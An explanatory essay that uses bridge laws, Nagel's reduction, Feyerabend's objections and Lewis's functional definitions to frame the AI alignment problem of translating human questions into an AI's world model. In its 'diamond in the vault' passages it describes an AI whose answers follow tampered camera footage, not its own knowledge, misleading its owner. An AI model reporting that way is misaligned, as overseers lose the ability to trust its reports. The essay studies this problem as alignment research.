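# Bridge Laws and Intertheoretic Reduction as Models for Translating Human Questions into an AI's Ontology

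## Two models of the world and the map between them

In an intertheoretic reduction, scientists show that the laws of one theory follow, exactly or nearly, from the laws of another. The stock example is heat. Physicists first described heat in terms of temperature and pressure, and later explained much of that theory by the motion of molecules, although no single molecule has a temperature. Philosophers of science have argued for most of a century about what connects the two vocabularies in such cases, and about what to say when the connection is loose or missing.

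Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety have encountered a similar relation. People ask an AI system questions in human terms, about trees or diamonds or whether a patient is sick. The system may model the world in different and much finer terms, and a true answer then depends on translating its terms into human ones. The literature on reduction contains many attempts at such translation, including some instructive failures.

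### World models and ontologies

A world model is the internal description that a person or an AI uses to predict what will happen and what it will observe. People rely on one constantly. In an example from *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), an onlooker sees an action take place above water and recognizes at once that it would end in catastrophe without the water. AI researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators, video generators and models of how a system changes over time among the things called world models.

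*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that comes close enough to the best possible performance on a varied enough set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, even if nobody built one in. The proof also yields a procedure for extracting that model from the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Both theorems concern predictions that an outsider can recover, so they leave open how the agent internally divides up the world.

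An agent's ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations that its world model uses. (In philosophy the word also names the study of what exists, but computer scientists usually mean only the categories inside a particular system.) A human ontology includes trees and diamonds. An AI trained only to predict accurately need not share it, because any internal variables that produce accurate predictions will do. Such a system could easily lack the category "tree", because trees are not a single evolutionary group. An oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine. The system might still predict a forest's growth very well using some other taxonomy.

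Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that humans and machines conceptualize the world differently, and they illustrate this with board games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, and nobody has yet identified the general idea behind the move, if there was one. The evidence from chess is firmer, because researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that human players lacked and taught them to four top grandmasters. But earlier studies had also found traces of familiar human concepts, such as king safety, in chess engines. Since game programs have shown both unfamiliar and familiar concepts, these examples leave open whether the concept in a given human question has a counterpart in the machine.

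### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and too many moving parts for the owner to follow. The AI contains a predictor that takes the footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. Under some plans, a thief tampers with the camera and steals the diamond, but the footage looks as if nothing had happened. The owner wants to ask whether the diamond is still in the vault.

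Suppose the predictor tracks only the type, position and motion of each particle. It has no variable for diamonds or vaults. The particles determine where the diamond is, but the owner needs a recipe for getting that answer from them. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a reference page on AI alignment, measures the amount of diamond by the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Starting from that definition, the recipe can find the clusters of particles that make up carbon atoms, keep the atoms with four carbon neighbours at bonding distance, and group them into lumps. It then has to find the metal that forms the vault's walls and check whether a lump lies inside. It also has to follow the original lump through time, since a thief might have left a different diamond of the same size.

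In Christiano's formalization of the general situation, the person and the AI each have a world model with four parts, one of which they share.

| Part | Human model | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Possible courses of events | S, in terms of diamonds, thieves and cameras | S′, in terms of particles |
| How probable each one is | P | P′ |
| Possible observations | Ω, camera footage | Ω, the same footage |
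| What each course of events would look like | O: S → Ω | O′: S′ → Ω |

An element s of S is a whole history, for example one in which a thief enters at midnight and leaves with the diamond. For short, one can call it a state of the human model, and call s′ a state of the AI's. Questions in ordinary language have their meaning in the human model. Christiano represents this by a function Answer(q, p), which takes a question q and a probability distribution p over S and returns a reply such as "probably not". The missing piece is the correspondence map,

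c: S′ → S,

which takes each state of the AI's world model to a state of the human one. The recipe for finding the diamond among the particles is a small part of c. Given footage ω, the intended answer is

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

The formula is evaluated from the inside out. It starts with P′, discards every particle history that would not have produced the footage ω, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Applying c then gives each human state s the total probability of the particle histories that c sends to it. The final step is to give the answer that a person with exactly those beliefs would give. If there is a 97 percent probability that the lump of carbon is miles away, the intended answer is that the diamond is almost certainly gone, however good the footage looks.

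A person who had only the footage would condition the human model instead, computing Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)), and would reply that the diamond is there, because a diamond on its pedestal is the most likely cause of a video of one. The two answers agree whenever the camera shows what is in the room, so it is impossible to tell from training examples of that kind which answer an AI has learned to give.

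Christiano assumes that the human model is rich enough for a map c to make sense, though c will drop whatever has no human counterpart. The formula does not determine c, because countless functions map S′ to S. Nearly all of them are absurd, and we need some reason to call one of them right. Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they cannot specify precisely what these functions should do, or even why we should expect them to exist. Their rough idea is that each model makes good predictions because it somehow corresponds to reality, and that c should join the two correspondences end to end. They suggest that a better philosophical understanding of the relation might be one way to approach the problem.

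### Theories, reductions and bridge laws

Philosophers of science have worked on a problem closely related to that one. A theory here is a set of general laws, stated in its own vocabulary, from which people derive predictions. On Ernest Nagel's classic mid-twentieth-century account, reducing a theory means deducing its laws from those of another theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* explains that this deduction needs extra premises whenever the reduced theory has a term that the reducing theory lacks. Newton's mechanics describes masses, positions and velocities, so its laws alone don't imply any law about temperature. A bridge law supplies the missing premise by linking a term of the reduced theory to terms of the reducing one. For example, physicists identify the temperature of a gas, up to a constant factor, with the mean kinetic energy of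 its molecules.

Answering the owner's question has a similar structure to reduction. The AI's particle model corresponds to the reducing theory, and the owner's world of diamonds and thieves corresponds to the reduced one. A statement of which arrangements of particles count as diamond serves as a bridge law. With such a statement for every term in the human ontology, one could build c term by term. Locating the diamonds, people and cameras in a particle history would then give a state of the human model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap described reduction itself in the 1930s as a relation of translation, or at least as the unification of all knowledge within one language.

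The mistake of answering from the footage also has a precedent. In 1956, John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed that one theory reduces to a second if the second explains all the same observations and can predict as much or more from less data. Critics found this too weak because it requires no link between what the two theories describe behind the observations. The thief in the vault exploits the same gap, since two models can agree on every frame of video and still disagree about whether the diamond is there.

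The comparison is imperfect, partly because physicists have both theories written down, whereas an AI's world model is stored in a network's weights and nobody has a list of its terms. Physicists also want to explain laws, while the owner of the vault wants to know one fact about one night. Finally, old terms do not always survive a change of theory. Chemists once held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, but when the oxygen theory replaced this one, they dropped the term rather than looking for a counterpart. A human question could also contain a term that has no counterpart in the AI's model.

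### From ontological crises to latent knowledge

The problem entered AI research through work on agents' goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose ontology changes after its utility function, which assigns each state a number for how desirable it is, has been defined in the old ontology. For example, the agent's goal might be to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum ontology that may not mention atoms, it is unclear what the goal refers to. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and proposed a map φ from the new ontology O₁ back to the old one O₀. If U is the utility function on the old states, U(φ(s)) gives a value to each new state s. The intended answer follows the same plan, with a question in place of the utility function.

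De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. His method searches for φ together with a map in the other direction, such that an agent can translate a state, predict with the other model, translate back, and get nearly the prediction it would have made directly. In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five squares. The best map found sent each end square to the matching end square and split the middle square about evenly between the two inner squares of the old corridor, so the agent's goal was still to be at the right-hand end. This is a very small success, since the two corridors differ only in length. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

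Philosophy of science came in explicitly with a master's thesis at the University of Tartu. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argued that researchers had been treating several problems as one, and sorted the cases in which a model becomes finer or coarser by how hard they are:

- The easiest are those where a bridge law exists, as with heat and molecular motion.
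- Harder are cases of multiple realizability, in which several different lower-level states realize one higher-level property. Pain is the usual example, since it may go with different physical states in different brains.
- Hardest are cases of incommensurability, Paul Feyerabend's term for theories whose concepts bear no logical relation to each other. Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass are an instance, and here Pärnpuu thought that an agent would need some real understanding of the theories involved.

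The ranking is useful for sorting cases, but philosophers dispute some of the claims behind it. Nagel rejected Feyerabend's argument, and several later philosophers deny that multiple realizability is an obstacle to reduction.

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues moved the problem from goals to questions and from designed agents to trained networks. They credited de Blanc with the earliest write-up of the problem they knew of. In *ARC's first technical report*, the notice announcing the report, the Alignment Research Center described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues consider a deep mismatch in physics, as in the particle model, a handy mental picture but think it unlikely in practice. They worry far more about messy mismatches that nobody could describe as a difference between higher and lower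 levels.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even when all the training feedback is correct. Their formal questions refer by name to variables in a single model of the environment, so the translation is in effect already done, and the difficulty they prove would remain even if c were known. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) comes closer to the translation problem, using an account descended from Nagel's to define one way a network can understand the system it models.

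There are five competing views about what could make a correspondence map the right one. The oldest is that bridge laws connect the terms of the two models one at a time. Defenders of functional definitions say that a human concept picks out whatever plays a certain role, so we find its counterpart by looking for what plays that role in the AI's model. Others expect good predictors to arrive at shared abstractions, in which case much of the map would already exist. According to the argument from multiple realizability, a human concept can instead correspond to a long and perhaps open-ended list of machine states. The fifth view is that reduction is approximate, so the human model is slightly false by the standards of the AI's model, and the map can recover only a corrected version of it. These views differ on whether structure alone can fix what a term means, whether a human concept has a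 single counterpart in the machine, whether a map that fits familiar cases still holds in new ones, and whether an answer that comes through an imperfect map can be true.

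## Bridge laws and the derivation of one theory from another

The case for bridge laws starts with physics, where connecting temperature to the motion of molecules lets physicists answer questions about heat from premises that mention only molecules. The hope is that similar laws could connect human concepts such as "diamond" and "thief" to an AI's ontology, so that we could answer questions about diamonds and thieves from premises stated in the AI's terms.

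### Nagel's two conditions

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel set two formal conditions for a reduction. Connectability requires assumptions that link each term peculiar to the reduced theory with something the reducing theory describes. Derivability requires that all the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from the reducing theory and those assumptions. Nagel required only "suitable relations" between the two sets of terms (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and philosophers still argue about what makes a relation suitable.

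In a homogeneous reduction, the reducing theory already contains every technical term of the reduced one, so the derivation needs no bridge laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel's example was the derivation of Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's mechanics. Strictly, Newton's mechanics yields only a close approximation to that law. In a heterogeneous reduction, the reducing theory lacks at least one term, as mechanics lacks "temperature". An AI that shared our concepts of diamond and vault would be a homogeneous case. Its owner would still have to find those concepts in the network, but wouldn't have to build them out of anything else. The particle model from the vault example is a heterogeneous case.

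According to Anderson's *The Reduction of Theories*, Nagel considered whether a bridge law follows from the meanings of its words, is a convention, or reports a fact. Meaning alone can't connect temperature with molecular energy, because the word "temperature" as used in thermodynamics implies nothing about molecules. Since nobody can measure the molecules' mean energy directly, physicists may adopt the convention that a thermometer measures it. But they can also estimate that energy from experiments that don't involve measuring temperature, then check whether the two are proportional. In that case, the same sentence reports a fact. Nagel thought the law could be read either way, depending on the context.

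The owner of the vault needs the factual reading. The owner could stipulate that some variable inside the AI means "the diamond is present", and no evidence could refute this, even if the variable tracked only the picture on the screen.

*Nagel on reduction* points out that Nagel also allowed bridge laws to be either biconditionals ("a gas has this temperature if and only if its molecules have that mean energy") or one-way conditionals. One-way conditionals could be enough for c, which only runs from the AI's terms to human ones, but together they would have to cover every state. A rule that classifies one arrangement of carbon atoms as a diamond doesn't determine whether any other arrangement is one.

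### The pressure in a sealed flask

The gas example illustrates both conditions. In *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, Tešić works through it in detail, treating a gas as a large number of tiny elastic balls that obey Newton's laws.

Take N such molecules, each of mass m, in a cubic box with sides of length L and volume V. A molecule that hits a wall head-on at speed vₓ bounces back at the same speed, so it transfers momentum 2mvₓ to the wall. It crosses the box and returns after a time 2L/vₓ. Dividing the momentum by the time gives an average force of mvₓ²/L, and dividing again by the wall's area L² gives a pressure of mvₓ²/V. Adding up the contributions of all N molecules gives

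pV = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩,

where p is the pressure and the angle brackets stand for an average over the molecules. The molecules have no preferred direction, so the average of vₓ² is one third of the average of v², the square of the full speed. A molecule's kinetic energy E is ½mv². Hence

pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩.

Everything so far is mechanics, and temperature hasn't appeared. The bridge law brings it in:

⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT,

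where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Substituting this into the mechanical equation gives

pV = NkT,

which is the Boyle–Charles law of thermodynamics.

Justifying the bridge law only by the fact that it makes the two equations match would be circular. Tešić gives an independent reason, following a textbook argument by Richard Feynman. In this argument, a frictionless piston separates two gases. The piston moves until the pressures are equal, but it keeps jiggling because the molecules strike it unevenly. The jiggling transfers energy from the gas with the more energetic molecules to the other until their mean kinetic energies are equal. Temperatures also equalize, as when a hot iron rod is put in a bucket of cold water. Two gases therefore have the same temperature when their molecules have the same mean kinetic energy,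 and the factor (3/2)k only reflects the choice of temperature scale.

Suppose a rigid, sealed one-litre flask holds helium at 300 K and 100 kilopascals, and someone asks what will happen to the pressure if the flask is heated to 330 K. By the bridge law, the mean kinetic energy of the molecules rises by a tenth, from 6.21 × 10⁻²¹ to 6.83 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The volume and the number of molecules (about 2.4 × 10²²) stay the same, so by the mechanical equation the pressure also rises by a tenth, to 110 kilopascals.

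A person who had never heard of molecules could get the same answer from pV = NkT, treating Nk as a constant measured for that flask. The derivation guarantees that the two routes agree. Let s′ stand for the condition of the molecules at one moment (rather than a whole history), and let F′ and F be the predictions that mechanics and thermodynamics give for a later moment. Then

c(F′(s′)) = F(c(s′)).

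Predicting with molecules and then translating the result into temperatures gives the same answer as translating first and then predicting with temperatures. De Blanc's method for ontological crises searches for maps with roughly this property, but here we can prove from the laws that it holds.

### From the gas to the vault

For the flask, c calculates the temperature by averaging the molecules' kinetic energies and multiplying by 2/(3k). Most of the bridge laws for the vault would be far longer, but each would serve the same purpose.

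The main attraction is that deduction preserves truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasizes. If the laws of mechanics, the bridge law and the auxiliary assumptions are all true, the gas law must also be true. The same holds for single facts. If the AI is right about where the carbon atoms are and the bridge law for diamonds is true, the translated answer about the diamond is true, even if no camera could confirm it.

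A derivation also explains why the human description worked, and under what conditions. The gas law follows only if the molecules take up almost no space and barely attract each other, so it fails in a strongly compressed gas. Similarly, people's rule that a diamond on the screen means a diamond in the room would follow from the particle model only if nobody had tampered with the camera. Anyone who wrote out the derivation would have to state this condition, and could then ask the AI whether it held on the night in question.

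Bridge laws can be wrong, which limits how much confidence the translated answer deserves. *Coherence and Reduction* (2021) describes Tešić's reasons for treating the bridge law as a separate premise with its own probability. The mechanical equation does not entail the gas law by itself, and scientists may differ in how much they trust the bridge law. Suppose the owner is 99 percent sure of what the AI's model implies about the particles and, independently, 80 percent sure of the bridge law for diamonds. The deduction then guarantees only that the conclusion is at least about 79 percent probable.

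Another worry is that a reduction could be trivial. In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) defend an updated version of Nagel's account, and Tešić describes two restrictions they place on the auxiliary assumptions. The reduced theory must not follow from those assumptions alone, and the assumptions must not use concepts foreign to the reducing theory. Both restrictions are useful for translation. A map that answered from the footage alone would violate the spirit of the first, because it would not use the AI's knowledge. The updated account also allows partial reductions, in which scientists connect only some of the terms and derive only some of the laws. An owner could therefore get reliable answers about carbon and metal long before anyone had a bridge law for "theft".

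### Searching for a reduction by brute force

With unlimited computing power, one could try to find the bridge laws by search instead of insight. One would write human physics in a formal language, assuming it is accurate enough, and then search for a proof that the AI's predictor reduces to that physics under normal conditions. Such a proof would contain a correspondence between the two ontologies, so one would not need to train a separate system to report the information the predictor contains.

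Physicists already do something similar when they show that general relativity gives nearly the same results as Newtonian mechanics where gravity is weak and speeds are low. There is also an argument that the search should have a unique best result, because human physics would not be grounded in anything if it matched the true physics equally well in several incompatible ways.

That argument is too quick. Newton's laws are the same everywhere in space, so a map that places every object one metre east of its real position preserves all of them, yet nobody concludes that Newtonian mechanics is about nothing. People fix positions by looking at things and pointing to them. The search would need to use the camera footage in a similar way, and that would still leave much undetermined about whatever the camera can't see.

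The predictor might also look very little like a theory of physics:

- Its variables could mix levels, with some for molecules and others for whole people. This seems manageable, since physicists work with mixtures too. Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), remarked that what people call statistical thermodynamics is itself a mixture of statistical ideas and older ones about heat.
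- It could use several models of physics at once. The map would then need a rule for cases where they disagree.
- It could rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that predict well without being laws. This is the worst case for a derivation, which needs general laws to start from. If the predictor has only a rule of thumb about what cameras show after a break-in, it may contain no fact about the diamond to translate.

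Even after a complete success, the question of whether someone stole the diamond would require a second set of bridge laws, from physics to everyday language. Human physics has terms for carbon and temperature but none for ownership.

### Feyerabend's objection

Feyerabend attacked both of Nagel's conditions. He accepted that Nagel's account fits simple generalizations such as "all ravens are black" fairly well. But he argued that when scientists move to a new general theory, they replace the old ontology and change the meanings of the old terms, so they cannot derive the old theory, in its original sense, from the new one.

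One of Feyerabend's examples comes from medieval physics. According to the impetus theory, a thrown object keeps moving because an inner force, its impetus, pushes it along. In empty space the object moves at constant speed in a straight line, as in Newton's mechanics. Medieval thinkers even suggested measuring impetus as mass times velocity, which is how Newton measured momentum. The obvious bridge law is "impetus = momentum", but it is false even though the two quantities have the same value. Feyerabend argued that impetus is supposed to cause the motion, whereas momentum results from it, and that in Newton's mechanics nothing has to push a body that moves steadily. If we instead define impetus as a Newtonian force, its value is zero.

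Feyerabend made the same case about temperature. Classical thermodynamics defines the ratio of two temperatures by the heat that an ideal reversible engine takes in at one and gives off at the other, and requires the result to be the same for every working substance. He held that this definition and requirement together imply that the second law of thermodynamics holds without exception. But in the kinetic theory, small amounts of heat can fluctuate between a colder body and a hotter one, so no mechanical quantity is temperature in the classical sense.

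Redefining "temperature" as mean kinetic energy doesn't help. Nagel pointed out that physicists would then derive a sentence that looks like the gas law but has a different sense. To get the original law, they would need a factual hypothesis that connects the old sense with the new. Feyerabend agreed, and added that the hypothesis is false, because nothing in nature satisfies the old definition exactly. The owner of the vault faces a similar danger, since the AI might use "diamond" in its own sense and so answer a different question.

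Everyday language has this problem too. People once argued that if the Earth were round, anyone on its far side would fall off. Feyerabend took this to show that "down" used to mean a single direction throughout space. Newton's physics has no such direction, so a question that uses the word in that sense has no true answer to translate.

Critics asked what a person who knows nothing about molecules could mean by saying that some milk is at 10 °C. Feyerabend accepted that such a person has a concept of temperature, and that a physicist may use the old and new concepts on different occasions. He objected only to using both in one argument, since their principles contradict each other. His objection applies to the intended answer because its formula starts with probabilities over the AI's states and finishes the calculation in human terms.

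But the contradiction matters only if the answer depends on the disputed principle, and the flask calculation doesn't use the strict second law. If the flask exchanges heat with a room at a steady temperature, the mean kinetic energy of its molecules typically fluctuates by about five parts in a trillion, too little to matter to someone asking whether the pressure will rise by a tenth. The answer is therefore still good, though Feyerabend may be right that the classical concept of temperature fits nothing exactly.

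### Replies, and a theory that nobody wrote

In 1970, Nagel criticized the claim that the meaning of every term in a theory depends on that theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his criticism incisive. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues argue that the supposed difficulties with Nagel's account either disappear on inspection or are substantive philosophical questions that don't refute it. In their version, bridge laws are factual claims and need not be identities. Scientists derive a corrected form of the old theory, which has to keep the old theory's essential terms and fit the evidence at least as well.

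This answers the objection that the terms differ in meaning, because a factual claim can connect words that mean different things. Nagel had already made this point about headaches. In a passage Anderson quotes, he argues that if physiologists discover the exact bodily conditions in which headaches occur, they won't have shown that headaches are illusory or that "headache" is a synonym for some physiological description.

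The reply is weaker where an old term brings a false principle with it. To correct the impetus theory, someone has to decide to keep the quantity mv and drop the idea that it pushes a body along. Physicists could decide this because they had both theories and could see where the principles conflicted.

*Reduction without reductionism* (2009) separates the two conditions and defends connectability on its own. On this view, the usual criticisms apply at most to Nagel's idea that explaining a law means deducing it, and connectability works well when a reduction needs a complex representation of its subject. That suits the owner of the vault, who doesn't need to explain any law. The drawback of this defence is that it makes a science's explanatory power relative to how people formulate the science at a particular time.

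Nagel wanted both theories stated explicitly, with unambiguous rules of use, although he called this an ideal demand. An AI's trained network meets only half of it. The weights specify every arithmetic step exactly, so in one sense the network's theory is more explicit than most of physics, but it has no rules of use to show which numbers describe the diamond. A researcher who suspects that the human concept and the AI's model contradict each other therefore can't compare their principles as historians compare impetus with momentum. Feyerabend warned that such conflicts take a long time to demonstrate even between human languages, because the principles behind ordinary words are rarely written down. Further training can also change the network, and researchers would then need to recheck any bridge laws they had found.

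The replies to Feyerabend show that a difference in meaning doesn't rule out a true bridge law, but they give no method for finding one in a network. In the gas example, physicists could work out the missing link from pressure and volume, which appear in both theories. The owner and the AI share only the camera footage, which the thief can alter. The piston argument is a better guide because it identifies mean kinetic energy by what it does when two gases interact. A researcher could likewise look for a quantity that behaves in a given way, even among variables that nobody has named.

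## Defining a concept by the role it plays

Many philosophers think a human concept picks out whatever plays a certain role. "Diamond" might mean, roughly, the stuff that scratches glass, sparkles when cut and stays where people leave it. With such a definition, the owner of the vault would look for whatever plays the diamond role in the AI's model, and the bridge law for diamonds would follow. The owner wouldn't have to guess the law and add it to the model as an extra premise. David Lewis worked out the standard version of this view around 1970, using a logical device Frank Ramsey introduced in 1929.

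### From a detective story to a definition

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) explained the idea with a country-house murder. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners know nothing about X, Y and Z except what the detective tells them. Suppose they learn that the whole story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. They have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard, because the detective introduced the letters as names for whoever did those things.

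Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) contains the general method. Suppose, for example, that the owner of a burglar alarm thinks it is sometimes "alert", and has a one-sentence theory about this: "Opening a window makes the alarm alert, being alert makes it sound the siren, and entering the code stops it being alert." Call this sentence T(alert). "Alert" is the only new term in it, because the owner already understood all the other words, including "makes" and "stops".

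Now replace "alert" with a variable. The result, T(x), is a description that fits some states and not others, and any state that it fits is a realizer. Putting "there is an x such that" in front gives the Ramsey sentence:

∃x T(x).

It means that some state starts when a window opens, sounds the siren, and ends when someone enters the code. Ramsey observed that this sentence has the same consequences in the old vocabulary as the original theory, so anyone who only wants to predict the siren doesn't need the word "alert".

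The Ramsey sentence can't explain what "alert" means, since the word no longer occurs in it. Carnap therefore added a conditional, the Carnap sentence:

∃x T(x) → T(alert).

In other words, if any state fits the description, the alert state does. This conditional has no consequences in the old vocabulary except logical truths, so it makes no claim about how alarms work. Together with the Ramsey sentence, it is equivalent to the original theory. Carnap treated the Ramsey sentence as the theory's factual content and the conditional as the part that gives "alert" its meaning.

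Lewis thought that the conditional left too much open. If no state fits the description, the conditional is true whatever "alert" refers to, yet people say without hesitation that there is no such thing as phlogiston. If several states fit, "alert" refers to one of them, but nothing settles which. Lewis defined the term outright instead:

alert = the one and only x such that T(x).

If exactly one state fits, "alert" refers to that state, and otherwise it refers to nothing. To define many terms at once, one writes the theory as T(t₁, …, tₙ), replaces each new term with its own variable, and looks for a unique sequence of things that fits. The term tᵢ then refers to the i-th thing in the sequence. This avoids circularity when two concepts are defined in terms of each other, as belief and desire are.

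Lewis admitted that the definition adds to the original theory the claim that only one thing fits it. He thought it was an empirical question whether people understand theories as making that claim. His account is right if they would call a theory false on learning that two things fit it, and Carnap's is right if they would still call it true.

Hilary Putnam had objected that accounts of this kind make the terms of a false theory meaningless. Lewis replied that "the moon of Venus" refers to nothing, but we know very well what it would take for it to refer to something. This matters for translation because a question about a role that nothing fills can still have a true answer, such as "no" when someone asks whether a burning log is giving off phlogiston.

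### Deriving the bridge law

On Nagel's account, scientists need an extra assumption to connect the two vocabularies. Lewis argued that they can often deduce the connection. If a technician traces the alarm's circuits and finds an electrical state A that does everything the owner's theory requires, the argument has two premises:

- The alert state is whatever state plays role R (by the definition of "alert").
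- State A is the state that plays role R (by the circuit diagram).

It follows that the alert state is state A. Lewis expected scientists to identify mental states with brain states in the same way, using physiology in place of the circuit diagram. He also gave the example of a hormone, which biologists might at first define only as the substance that a certain gland secretes under certain conditions and that controls the rate of a certain reaction. When biochemists find the chemical formula of a substance that does this, they can identify it as the hormone, provided they also know that no other substance does the same. They might know this because the gland secretes nothing else, for instance. The piston argument about temperature has a similar form, where temperature's role is to become equal when two gases exchange energy.

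Lewis conceded that the reducing theory is sometimes too weak to show that only one thing fills the role. Scientists can then strengthen the theory, but he admitted that this amounts to assuming the bridge law. The deduction also does not remove the uncertainty that Tešić assigned to bridge laws. The owner of the vault would still have to be confident that the listed role is the role of diamonds, and that only one thing in the AI's model fills it. But these questions are more specific than whether to believe a bare statement linking diamonds to particles, and someone can investigate each of them.

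### An alarm with four states

Suppose the technician finds four electrical states in the alarm, any number of which can be on at once.

| State | Comes on when | Effect | Goes off when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a window opens | the siren sounds | someone enters the code |
| B | a window opens | the lights come on | the sun rises |
| C | the battery runs low | the siren sounds | someone changes the battery |
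| D | someone enters the code | the door unlocks | the door closes |

Only state A matches the owner's theory in all three respects, so "alert" refers to A. The technician can tell whether the alarm is alert by checking A directly. This is more reliable than listening for the siren, which also sounds when the battery is low. Checking A works even if a thief has cut the siren's wire tonight, because Lewis required only that a state typically play its role.

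The result depends on which states count as candidates. The state "A is on and the year is before 2100" has also had the right cause, effect and ending on every occasion so far. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, notes that one has to restrict the candidates to natural properties, which excludes gerrymandered ones like this. A circuit diagram suggests which states to consider, but nobody has a comparable list of candidates for a large neural network.

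In a second version of the alarm, the manufacturer has turned B into a backup. B now comes on when a window opens, sounds the siren and goes off when someone enters the code, just as A does. In his papers of 1970 and 1972, Lewis held that in such a case "alert" refers to nothing and the owner's theory is false. He later changed his mind. Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, a paper of 1994, preferred to say that the term is ambiguous, at least in some such cases, and compared it to "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons. The later verdict seems better for the purpose of answering questions. As long as A and B go on and off together, the owner gets the same answer on either reading. If a fault leaves only A working, the technician can report this and ask which state the owner cares about. (Some philosophers take cases with several realizers to be an argument against reduction itself.)

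The owner could also add a claim to the theory, such as that being alert makes the alarm phone the police. If only A has that effect, A is again the only realizer. But as Lewis noted, a stronger theory is less likely to fit several things and more likely to fit nothing.

In a third version, B is as it was in the table, but the code has no effect on A, which switches off by itself after ten minutes. No state now fits the whole theory. Lewis said that a term should then refer to the nearest near-realization, the thing that fits a slightly weakened or corrected version of the theory, provided that one candidate is nearest and that it is near enough. A matches the theory in two of three respects, while B and C each match in one. If two out of three is near enough, "alert" refers to A. If A also stopped sounding the siren, all three states would tie with one match each, and "alert" would refer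 to nothing.

Even when A is near enough, a true answer can mislead. An owner who hears that the alarm is alert will expect the siren to continue until someone enters the code, but it will stop after ten minutes. The technician should therefore give the correction along with the answer.

The vault owner's theory could easily have two realizers. Suppose the theory is that putting the diamond on the pedestal makes it present, that its presence makes a diamond appear on the screen, and that removing it ends its presence. As long as nobody tampers with the camera, the lump of carbon on the pedestal and the video signal in the cable fit this theory equally well. To exclude the signal, the owner has to add something like "covering the camera does not end the diamond's presence".

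Lewis had more or less predicted this difficulty. His old terms could be any words that people already understood, and he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if someone who allowed only observational terms ran into trouble with multiple realizations. He gave a similar reply to John Winnie, who had proved that scientific theories can't have a unique realization. Winnie's proof allows words such as "bigger than" to change their meaning when applied to unobservable things, whereas Lewis kept their meanings fixed. (Newman's objection that a definition by structure alone is nearly empty concerns definitions that hold almost nothing fixed.) The owner and the AI share only the camera footage, so the owner will need other ways to fix what words like "pedestal" and "covering" stand for in the AI's model.

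### Collecting the platitudes

The alarm's owner already had a theory, but nobody has written down the theory that defines "diamond", "theft" or "pain". For mental states, Lewis proposed collecting the platitudes about what causes them, what they cause and how they relate to one another (toothache is a kind of pain, for example). A platitude here is something everyone believes and knows that everyone else believes. A platitude can need many conditions. In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis limits the claim that red things cause experiences of redness to cases with normal light, a suitable distance, normal eyesight and normal surroundings.

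Lewis did not think that anyone had actually introduced words for mental states as parts of a theory. He called that story a myth, but a good one if the words mean what they would have meant had it been true. In 1994 he compared our knowledge of everyday psychology to our knowledge of grammar. People can tell whether a particular prediction conforms to the principles of everyday psychology, but they can't state those principles systematically. This is a problem for translation because the owner of the vault would have to write the principles down.

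Some platitudes will be false, so Lewis didn't require a realizer to satisfy them all. He combined them into a cluster that is true of anything that satisfies most of them. With three platitudes P₁, P₂ and P₃, the cluster is

(P₁ and P₂) or (P₁ and P₃) or (P₂ and P₃).

The alarm state that ignores the code satisfies only two of the three platitudes, but it satisfies this cluster exactly. Suppose B also came on when a window opened and went off when someone entered the code, but turned on the lights instead of the siren. Then A and B would both satisfy the cluster, and the owner could choose between them only by deciding whether the siren matters more to being alert than the code does.

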